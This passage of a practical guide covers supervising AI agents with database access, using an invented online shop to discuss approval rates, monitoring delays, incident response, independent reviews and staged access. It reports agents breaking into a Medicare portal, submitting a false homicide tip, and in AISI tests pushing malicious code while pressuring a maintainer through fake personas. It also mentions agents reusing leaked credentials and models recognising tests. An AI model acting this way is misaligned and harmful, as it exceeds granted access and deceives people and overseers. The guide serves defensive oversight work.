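The result doesn't separate the effects of automation bias, fatigue and unfamiliarity with the commands. The testers had no database of their own at risk, so an employee responsible for the customer records might do better. But erasing the wrong Anna Berg's records looks routine, so it might be harder to catch than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison because it sells the product in which the monitor replaces the person.

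If the shop's approver did no better than the testers, approval of an ordinary change would pay for itself only when the potential loss exceeded about $11,000. At the same catch rate, if 1 in 100 of the 730 erasures a year were wrong, she would catch one of the seven errors. An operator that writes "human approval" next to a risk and then treats the risk as closed is assuming a catch rate closer to 100%.

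The shop can measure how often its approver catches wrong erasure requests by planting one a week, aimed at a dummy account so that nothing is lost if she approves it. After a year it would have 52 cases. If she caught 26 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%, a wide range but much better than a guess. The planted requests would also make wrong ones common enough for her to have reason to look for them.

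What the approver reads first may also matter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how people supervise coding agents inside AI companies. It applies hazard-analysis methods designed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic company reconstructed from public documents. These methods look for accidents that happen even when no single part has failed.

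Carlucci and colleagues model a reviewer who receives the agent's code together with its explanation of what the code does. She reads the explanation before or alongside the code and confirms the agent's stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They did not observe any reviewers, so this is a hypothesis about practice, though a believable one.

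At the shop, the approval screen might read "Erase account 51907, Anna Berg, as requested in her email". The name is right and there was an email, so most people would click approve. The shop could instead show the employee the email and both accounts, have her choose one, and only then reveal the agent's choice. If the two choices differ, the erasure stops. This takes longer but is manageable for two requests a day.

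### Approval for thousands of agents

Security practitioners object that human approval does not scale to large numbers of agents. *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from TechTarget's coverage of the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will deploy thousands of agents and warns that keeping a human in the loop is not always advisable.

A company with 1,000 agents like the shop's would have 50,000 changes to approve each day. At three minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, the work of more than 300 full-time employees. Approving only the 2,000 erasures would take 100 hours, the work of about 13 employees.

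The objection is therefore decisive against requiring approval for every request, and it still has some force against requiring it selectively. The company could probably pay 13 people, but each of them would handle a request every three minutes all day, in conditions that seem very likely to cause fatigue. There is little research to help, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

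The best response to a shortage of approvers is to reduce the number of actions that need approval. With the 48-hour hold and an automated daily check, only doubtful erasures need a person's approval, and a script can handle requests that arrive on a standard form. If there are still more irreversible actions than people can check properly, the company should withdraw some agents' permission to take them, because the actions are no safer when approvers are scarce.

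### Reviewing afterwards

A review of a completed action can still prevent harm if it finishes before the damage becomes permanent:

*time to flag + time in the queue + time to decide + time to reverse < time until the damage is permanent*

Suppose the shop's monitor takes 30 minutes to flag a wrong address, an employee opens the alarm 20 minutes later, and she spends 5 minutes reviewing it and another 5 correcting the order. That takes an hour in total, so if the parcels leave at four o'clock, she can correct a wrong address entered at two but not one entered at half past three. The shop could therefore require an employee to approve every address change made after three o'clock, and have employees handle alarms in order of deadline instead of arrival.

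During the same half-hour delay, the shop's agent would normally make about three changes, but an agent stuck in a loop that makes one change a second would make 1,800. A circuit breaker has to stop the looping agent because a reviewer would arrive far too late.

Even the companies that build the models accept delays of this length. According to the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of 30 minutes. Both OpenAI and Anthropic monitor an agent's session after it has ended, so a reviewer may approve the code and merge it into the shared codebase before the monitor's result arrives. Operators therefore need to know when a monitor examines the traffic as well as how much of it is examined.

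People read very little of what the monitors produce. Carlucci and colleagues report that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which draws on newer disclosures, reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000. Those 50 represent at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs were escalated for review.

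Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 200 full-time employees, so Anthropic understandably doesn't do it. But when people read only 50 a week, they are mostly checking whether the automated filters work and can't be expected to catch a particular harmful action. The shop has only one or two alarms a day, so an employee can read them all, plus a random sample of the changes that raised no alarm.

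Small operators may lose this advantage as the work grows. Carlucci and colleagues describe a drift in which exceptions to permissions pile up, someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review process stays the same while the number of changes rises. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken supervision. Tests can also weaken when an agent writes much of the code and the tests for it, because its mistakes may become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work.

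To detect this drift, Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the time from alert to intervention, the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. The shop could record these monthly. The researchers have not confirmed that the drift happens in practice, because that requires operational data that only the companies have.

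### Two discoveries that came months late

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data and read parts of the portal's internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

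OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report after the weekend, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

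OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. Services Australia then took five days to close the portal. This last delay was the shortest, but it is the most relevant to ordinary operators, which may receive a similar email about their own systems. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI has learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that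 Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. Kwon said this earlier detection had allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to a different breach within 48 hours.

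Anthropic also discovered an incident late. On 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone matching the description in the area. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. It published its report on 9 October.

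According to the report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A policy engine that refused form submissions by default would have closed that gap.

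Anthropic said the incident had minimal real-world impact, while the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Both positions are reasonable. The tip did little harm because the police website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, caught it. If the tip had reached homicide investigators, they could have acted on it for more than two months before anyone told them it was false.

Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search transcripts of past tests for security incidents, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found an incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

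These searches are expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its retrospective review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site instead of the planned two when they examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, and that the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. The shop has only about 365,000 tool calls a year to search, so its search would cost much less, provided that it kept the logs and that they contain enough detail to tell a good erasure from a bad one.

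### A malicious contribution that a person refused

Human review worked in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

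In the worst incident, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project and invented several online personas to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. According to AISI's account, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

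The maintainer had some advantages over the shop's approver. Maintainers tend to be suspicious of code from strangers, whereas the shop's approver has seen the agent get hundreds of erasures right. The code also stayed out of the project until the maintainer accepted it, so waiting did no harm. The shop can copy this by having unapproved erasures expire instead of going through. This was a single refusal, though, and it doesn't establish how often maintainers catch such code.

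AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the first runs, and contained the activity within about an hour. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

An order to stop can come too late even when the monitor has worked. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the alarm may sit in a queue before it reaches the person in charge, or that person may recognise the problem at once but have to follow a slow procedure before acting.

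They also found that AI companies' published rules name someone who can expand an agent's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to scale it back. Someone may hold that power without being named in public documents. The shop can avoid this problem by letting any employee on duty stop the agent without asking permission, and letting only the agent's named owner restart it. If the stop turns out to be unnecessary, staff only have to look up orders by hand for an hour.

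Software can also stop the agent first and let a person review the action afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built for the company's cyber evaluations, that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This order suits an operator that doesn't have staff on duty around the clock.

When AISI discovered its incident, it declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A production system also has data to restore and customers to inform. For the shop, the full procedure would be:

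1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** The shop disables the agent's database account and tells the credential broker to issue no more logins. It also looks for accounts and keys that the agent created or found. In AISI's tests, one agent left account credentials behind, and agents in later runs discovered and reused them.
2. **End its sessions.** A connection that is already open may keep working after the shop has disabled the account behind it. An administrator has to close the agent's database connections and log it out of any websites.
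3. **Cut its network access.** This covers credentials the shop has overlooked. The shop should disconnect the agent's machine but not wipe it, because investigators will need what is on it.
4. **Halt queued work.** Erasures in the 48-hour hold will go ahead on schedule even if the agent that requested them is gone. Scheduled jobs, unsent emails and tasks passed to other agents can also outlive it.
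5. **Restore from backups the agent cannot reach.** The shop needs a copy from before the damage began, which may be well before the first alarm.
6. **Notify those affected.** These may be customers, suppliers or another organisation whose systems the agent touched. The law may set deadlines, but it makes sense to send a first message before the investigation is complete, as OpenAI concluded too late in the Medicare case.

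The first three steps belong in a single script, since an agent that has lost one route may still have another. The shop should run that script on a test copy and time it, so that it finds out before a real incident if the employee has to search for the administrator's password first.

If the shop restored the whole database from last night's backup, it would lose every order placed since then. It is safer to restore the backup alongside the live database and use it to replace only the damaged records.

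The agent's erasure tool deletes a customer's record together with its backup copies, so for erasures the shop has no backup that the agent cannot reach. The shop could instead have the agent request the erasure and a separate program delete the backup copies only after the 48-hour hold and the daily check. It would also need a list of the customer numbers it has properly erased, because restoring an older copy could bring their records back.

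### What stopping cannot undo

Stopping an agent prevents further actions, and restoring a backup repairs the operator's own data. Neither undoes what has already happened outside the operator's systems. Services Australia blocked further access through its portal by taking it offline, but the agent had retrieved the data almost three months earlier. AISI's agents had sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and ending the tests could not remove these from the recipients' computers.

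The operator can sometimes limit the consequences by acting quickly. A person who received a false message may not have acted on it yet, and a parcel sent to the wrong address may still be with the courier. The operator can't send corrections to people it can't identify, which is another reason to keep a log of what the agent sent and to whom.

If the agent has erased the wrong Anna Berg's record and the backups are gone, stopping the agent will not restore it. The shop can reconstruct part of the record from payment records and old emails, as Crane did for his customers, but will have to ask her for the rest.

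## Commissioning an independent security review before deployment

The online shop would rather find a fault in its erasure procedure on a test copy than after losing a customer's record. Its own staff will find some faults, but they designed the procedure and may share the mistaken assumption behind it. In an independent security review, people with no stake in the launch look for the faults the staff missed.

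### What makes a reviewer independent

Besides having no part in building, selling or launching the agent, a reviewer needs access to the evidence and the freedom to report what she finds. An outside consultant with every log may still have to let the launch manager change her draft, and a colleague from another department who can write freely may be given only a slide presentation.

Evaluators of AI models use similar criteria. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

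An operator has roughly four kinds of reviewer to consider:

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal second team | Knows the systems and can see everything | Shares an employer, and often assumptions, with the builders |
| Paid testing firm | Has seen other companies' mistakes | The operator pays it, sets its scope and can hire a rival next time |
| Certifier | Applies a published standard that the operator cannot edit | The standard may not cover the operator's worst harm |
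| Public institute | Answers to a government | Mostly examines advanced models, and few operators can commission it |

A reviewer's independence can depend more on who receives the report than on who employs the reviewer. An in-house engineer who reports to the shop's owner and loses nothing if the launch is delayed may be more independent than a firm hoping for next year's contract. If the shop hires a firm, it can set a fee that doesn't depend on the result, exclude firms that sell the supervisory tools or want the repair work, and have the report sent to the owner and the launch manager at the same time.

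Outside evaluators can have more or less freedom to publish their findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier so far, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

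The shop has no reason to publish its review, but it can look for a reviewer who has disagreed with a client in writing. METR did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Choosing a testing firm

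Buyers had no independent way to check whether a testing firm understood AI systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. A tester with years of experience in ordinary software may never have encountered prompt injection. CREST, an international non-profit body that accredits cyber security firms, responded in August 2026 with a standard and accreditation called Security Testing of AI. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the accreditation covers firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models, including systems used in business processes. The order-database agent is one such system.

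CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, testing methods and governance, according to IoT Insider. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, says in Professional Security that demand for the assessment came from CREST's members, whose clients wanted to know more about the members' credentials for testing AI. The members sell the tests, so they benefit from accreditation, but they also have a reason to keep it from firms that would devalue it.

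The new standard is easy to confuse with the requirements that CREST added to its penetration testing standard a month earlier, in July. Those requirements apply to firms that *use* AI in penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. A firm could meet them without ever having tested an agent. Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* (2026) notes that formal compliance and discipline processes back the July requirements, which is an improvement on voluntary pledges.

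Accreditation under the August standard is evidence that a firm had suitable people and methods when CREST assessed it. It does not show that those people will do the shop's review, that the shop has asked them to look for the right harms, or that the agent is safe. CREST describes the requirements as technology-agnostic, so they are unlikely to cover any one kind of agent in detail. The shop should ask who will do the work and request a sample report on an agent that can change data, because testing such an agent is very different from getting a chatbot to give a forbidden answer.

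The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) says the AI Tester Accreditation Programme would launch by the third quarter of 2026. The programme would help companies hire outside testers to jailbreak their products (get the AI to ignore its restrictions). An operator whose main worry is that an agent will accidentally mix up two customers also needs tests of ordinary work.

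### Agreeing the scope and handing over the material

The scope should start from the harms that matter to the shop: erasing the wrong customer, leaking the customer list, misdirecting a day's parcels and losing the backups. The shop and the reviewer then agree on what counts as a failure before testing begins. This is harder than for ordinary software because, as Mirto and colleagues point out, instructions such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context. For example, the shop and the reviewer might agree that when two customers share a name and the request comes from an unknown address, the agent must ask a person, and that picking an account by itself is a failure even if it picks correctly.

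The launch manager should not make the final decision on the review's scope. She may want to leave out an old login because the shop plans to replace it next month, even though the agent can still use it.

The reviewer needs four things from the shop:

- the list of everything the agent can reach
- the rules of the policy engine and the other tools, including the exceptions
- logs of the agent's past work, if there are any
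- a realistic test copy of the database and everything around it

The reviewer should check the access list against what is actually on the agent's machine, which may hold a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

Preparing the test copy takes the most work. Copying the real database would give the shop's customer list to an outside firm. But if the shop replaces every name with a unique invented one, the copy will no longer contain two customers named Anna Berg, and the reviewer will miss the shop's main problem. The invented data therefore has to preserve the duplicates, misspellings and customers with three accounts.

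The copy must also be unable to affect anything real. It should contain no production credentials, its emails should go to a dummy mailbox, and the agent should not get the open internet access that AISI allowed in its July tests. The shop and the reviewer should agree in writing on who can halt the tests and how soon the reviewer must report a dangerous fault (the same day seems reasonable).

### Testing the agent

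An agent can take a different path each time it gets the same task, so a single success proves little. Even if the agent handles the two Anna Bergs correctly in all 20 runs, its true error rate on that task could be as high as about 1 in 6. The reviewer should run many repeats of the few tasks that could do permanent damage, even if that leaves less time for harmless ones.

Mirto and colleagues warn that agents often fail because of how their parts work together, so testing each component separately is not enough. Suppose a shop's agent mistakes orders from two customers named Anna Berg for duplicates and merges them under one customer's account. The shop can undo this from the change history. But if that customer then asks the shop to erase their data and the agent correctly does so, the other customer's order is deleted too, along with its backup copies. A reviewer who tested merging and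 erasure separately would record a reversible mistake and a success, and would miss the permanent loss they can cause together.

The tests should cover ordinary requests, ambiguous requests, hostile text in the agent's inbox, and technical errors such as a failed login. The reviewer can reuse the planted cases the organization uses to measure its monitor, but should add some that nobody at the organization has seen.

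### Testing the supervisory tools

Outside reviewers found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee discovered several while spending three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one flaw they found could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored.

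Both companies have far more security staff than most operators, so the shop should not assume a tool works as installed. However, two reviews of in-house systems do not show how often commercial products fail. METR argues that companies should treat tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

The reviewer should answer four questions about the tools:

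- Does every route to the data pass through them?
- Can the agent's credentials change their rules or logs?
- What happens when they fail?
- Does an alarm reach someone able to act?

The reviewer can check whether every database change goes through the policy engine by comparing the engine's log with the database's own record of changes. If the database recorded 352 changes by the agent's account during the tests and the engine recorded 350, two changes bypassed the engine. To check connections to other services, she can try each one from the agent's machine; those without a permit should be refused.

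To test the agent's credentials, the reviewer logs in as the agent on the test copy and tries to edit a rule, delete a log entry and switch off an alarm. All three attempts should fail. The reviewer should also find out which people can do these things. In a small company, one administrator may manage the agent, the rules and the logs, and nobody else would be able to notice that person's mistakes. Requiring a second person to confirm each rule change would help, and rule changes are rare enough that this would add little work.

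Supervisory tools can fail without switching off completely, so the reviewer should also test what happens when they slow down, when the log's storage fills up and when a certificate expires. The hardest failure to spot is a monitor that has silently stopped working, because a working monitor also raises no alarms when nothing is wrong. The operator could send the monitor a known bad request every morning and have a separate program alert someone if no alarm follows.

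The best way to test the alarms is probably without warning. The reviewer triggers an alarm on a Saturday evening and measures how long it takes to cut off the agent's access. Alerting an employee within a minute achieves nothing if she cannot stop the agent. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security vendor, tells Professional Security that a company has "an experiment running in production" if it cannot say who would stop its agent at 2 a.m.

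### What a useful report contains

Each finding should be specific enough for someone to repair the fault and for someone else to check the repair. An invented finding on the order-database agent might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Some erasures become permanent before anyone has checked them. |
| Severity | High. A wrong erasure destroys a customer's record, and about 100 of the 730 erasures a year would escape the check. |
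| Evidence | The hold lasts 48 hours, but staff check pending erasures only at 10 a.m. on weekdays. On the test copy, the reviewer entered four wrong erasures on a Friday at 2 p.m. All four were permanent by Sunday afternoon, and Monday's list did not include them. |
| Owner | The database administrator, by name, within 14 days |
| Repair | An erasure goes ahead only after an employee has recorded the check, however long that takes. |
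| Retest | The reviewer entered four more wrong erasures on a later Friday. All four were still pending on Monday. She repeated the test over a public holiday with the same result. |
| What remains | The check itself is imperfect. Staff caught 17 of 20 wrong erasures in the test, so some will still get through. |

The hold and the daily check both worked as designed, but the fault was in their schedules. The shop's own staff could easily have missed it because they think of the check as daily.

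Both sides need to agree on a definition of severity before the tests begin. Otherwise the launch manager has an incentive to argue afterwards that each "high" finding should be a "medium". The last row is most likely to be missing from a real report, since everyone prefers a finding to end with a successful repair, but it is the row that the person deciding whether to launch needs most.

The report should also give the versions of everything the reviewer tested, and list what she did not test and what she asked for but did not get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model for this because it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

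### Repairing and testing again

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but its word is the only evidence, and the purpose of an independent review is to avoid relying on the developer's word.

The shop should therefore pay for the retest as part of the original contract, before the money and the reviewer's time run out. The reviewer should repeat the failed test, try slight variations of it, and check whatever else the repair might have affected. In the invented example, the shop made erasures wait for an employee, so the reviewer should also check what happens when that employee is on holiday. The reviewer closes the finding only after the repair passes, even if the launch date comes first.

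### Assessing a model and reviewing a deployment

Much of the public discussion of independent review concerns the companies that develop AI models. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a way to assess the AI systems that developers use internally, often before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three parts:

- Alignment: analysing the developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems.
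- Control: analysing whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- Acceleration of research: analysing how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company.

METR wants developers to work with it to produce this evidence and share it with the public. According to Reuters, METR asks them to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

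METR's question about control resembles the one the shop's reviewer asks about the supervisory tools. But METR is concerned with large-scale harm at a company that trains the model and runs it in many places at once, while the reviewer is concerned with one agent, its credentials and one database. Even a flawless assessment of the model would not show that the shop's backups disappear along with the records, and the reviewer could not find out how the developer trained the model.

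Reviewers know more about how to test an agent's permissions than about how to assess whether the AI might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but gives her own views, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk in powerful AI systems and companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could test. The shop can make testable claims about permissions, such as "The agent's account cannot delete a table", which a reviewer can check in a minute.

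An operator can still use model assessments. If outside evaluators report that a model often exceeds its authority, the operator has reason to rely less on its good behaviour and more on narrow permissions.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

State legislatures and the White House have moved towards outside audits of model developers, with state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) describes audit requirements as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress. In the meantime, developers decide how much access an evaluator gets.

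The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes the part on audits as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* lists the other signatories as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented this as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he says the agreements fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

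None of these measures provides for a review of an operator's installation, so the shop has to arrange one itself. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic would examine the developer's models and practices but have no reason to know which login the shop gave its agent. A vendor can truthfully advertise that independent auditors have examined its AI even if nobody has checked the customer's permissions.

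### How far to trust the result

Reviewers of AI developers often cannot share what they saw. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redaction. In the earlier review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood did not have that right, and they published only a broad summary of a 61-page report.

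An operator can show its reviewer everything it owns, but other companies own the model, the monitor's fixed instructions and the vendor's servers. The reviewer can test how these parts behave but cannot inspect them, and a vendor can change them soon after the review.

People often object to commercial reviews because the company under review pays for them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and says it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It relies on donors, who recently committed about $71 million in six months. The shop can't expect to get a reviewer like this and will have to pay for one. But unpaid reviewers can still depend on the companies they review. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.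 Payment therefore seems a poor reason to dismiss a review, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the findings and the firm doesn't control who reads them.

Qualified people are also scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to its founder, Beth Barnes. Six METR staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. In his experience, two auditors in a large environment make real findings in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined.

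This worries a small operator less. Two competent people could probably test all eight rows of the shop's access list in a week or two. A company with 1,000 agents would have to choose which ones to have reviewed, and it should pick those with the most dangerous access plus a few at random. The review will be of little use if the company submits only the agents it expects to do well.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) relays safety testers' finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Careful behaviour on the test copy is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be careful in production, especially if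 the copy looks artificial.

This objection is much weaker against tests of the controls. If the database account lacks permission to delete tables, the database will refuse the deletion whether or not the agent has recognised a test. The reviewer can also send the request herself, without involving the agent. The operator can therefore trust the review's findings about permissions, logs and alarms more than its findings about the agent's judgment, and a tight budget is better spent on testing the controls.

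If an outside review costs $15,000 and halves the shop's expected loss of $5,300 a year from harmful changes, it would take nearly six years to pay for itself, by which time the shop will have replaced the software several times. The better reason to pay for a review is the risk of a rare half-million-dollar loss, which the shop might not survive. If the budget is tight, a sensible compromise would be for someone inside the shop to do most of the review and an outside firm to spend a few days on the erasures, backups and alarms.

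### Changes that should trigger a new review

A review covers the system as it was that week. The shop should decide in advance which changes need another one, because after launch there will always be a reason to put it off. Medical regulators have a similar idea. The US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on plans in which the maker of an AI-enabled device sets out future changes ahead of time. The shop's list could start with the changes after which it already reruns its planted cases, namely a new model, a new tool or a new kind of work. It might also include:

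- new standing instructions for the agent or the monitor
- a new credential, data store or network route
- a much larger volume of the same work
- the removal or loosening of an approval step, a hold or a limit
- a new supervisory tool, or a change in what an existing one does when it fails
- a serious incident at the shop, or at another company that uses the same product

Most of these changes call for only a partial review. If the agent gets a tool for issuing refunds, the reviewer needs to test refunds and any harmful combination of refunds with what the agent could already do, but she need not repeat the Saturday alarm test. But a new model may affect every task, so she should rerun all the tests of the agent's behaviour. The permission tests can wait unless someone has also changed the permissions.

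After a serious incident, the shop also has to find out why it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents at AI companies. At a shop, as at OpenAI, the people who chose the controls are poorly placed to judge whether those controls were at fault.

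Any list will miss some changes, such as an unannounced model update from the vendor or a slow build-up of small exceptions to the rules. The shop could therefore also commission another review after a set time, such as a year after the last one, or after a set number of new exceptions, such as ten, whichever comes first.

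## Widening the agent's access in stages

An independent review reveals more about an agent's permissions than about how it will behave in production. The operator learns how it behaves by letting it do real work. Staged access limits the damage the agent can do in the meantime by starting it with little authority.

The online shop instead gave its agent every permission on the first day by running it under the database administrator's login.

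### A ladder for the order-database agent

Suppose the shop starts again, with six stages. The thresholds are illustrative, and another operator would choose its own.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence the shop collects | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | The whole job, on invented data | Results of planted cases; refused calls | 300 varied tasks produce no harmful change, and the controls refuse every forbidden call | A test fails (the shop repairs the fault and starts the stage again) |
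| 2. Live data, proposals only | Propose changes, using records that a program hands it | Each proposal and what the employee did instead | 300 proposals are harmless (about six days) | The agent makes a mistake that the test cases did not cover |
| 3. Read-only access | Search the database itself, answer staff and propose changes | Searches, records opened, proposals | Another 300 proposals are harmless | The agent opens records its task does not need |
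| 4. Canary release | Correct and merge orders for 10% of customers | Changes, alarms, time taken to undo a mistake | 20 days pass without a harmful change, and staff undo every planted mistake before the parcels leave | One harmful change or one failed undo |
| 5. All reversible changes | Correct and merge any order | The same, plus the weekly error rate | The hold, the approval step and the separate backup pass their tests | A harmful change to more than five orders, or a rising error rate |
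| 6. Erasures with approval | Erase one customer per call, after a person approves | Each erasure, the email behind it and the approver's decision | There is no higher stage, and approval stays | One wrong erasure gets past the approver |

In a canary release, a small share of users gets a new version of the software before everyone else. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to warn them of gas.

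### What each stage can reveal

The shop uses the test copy to check whether the agent can do the job and whether the controls block what they should. Mistakes there do no harm, provided that the copy is properly cut off from outside systems. (OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.) However, the shop wrote the test requests itself, so they include only the difficulties its staff thought of.

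Some live requests are ambiguous. For example, a customer writes "please cancel everything" without saying whether she means her order or her account. In the second stage, the shop sees how the agent interprets such an email, but a program still looks up the records.

With a read-only login, the agent searches for accounts itself. It may find one customer named Anna Berg and miss the other, so an agent that chose correctly when a program supplied both accounts may do worse. The shop also sees for the first time how many customers' records the agent opens and how much load its queries put on the database.

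The agent's changes first take effect in the canary stage. Some will fail halfway or conflict with an employee's edit to the same order. The PocketOS deletion began with an ordinary credential error, and an agent that only proposes changes encounters fewer such errors. The shop also learns whether its staff can undo a bad change before the parcel ships.

Ten per cent of customers account for only about five changes a day, too few to estimate an error rate. The agent should therefore keep proposing changes for the other 90%, and employees should keep checking those proposals.

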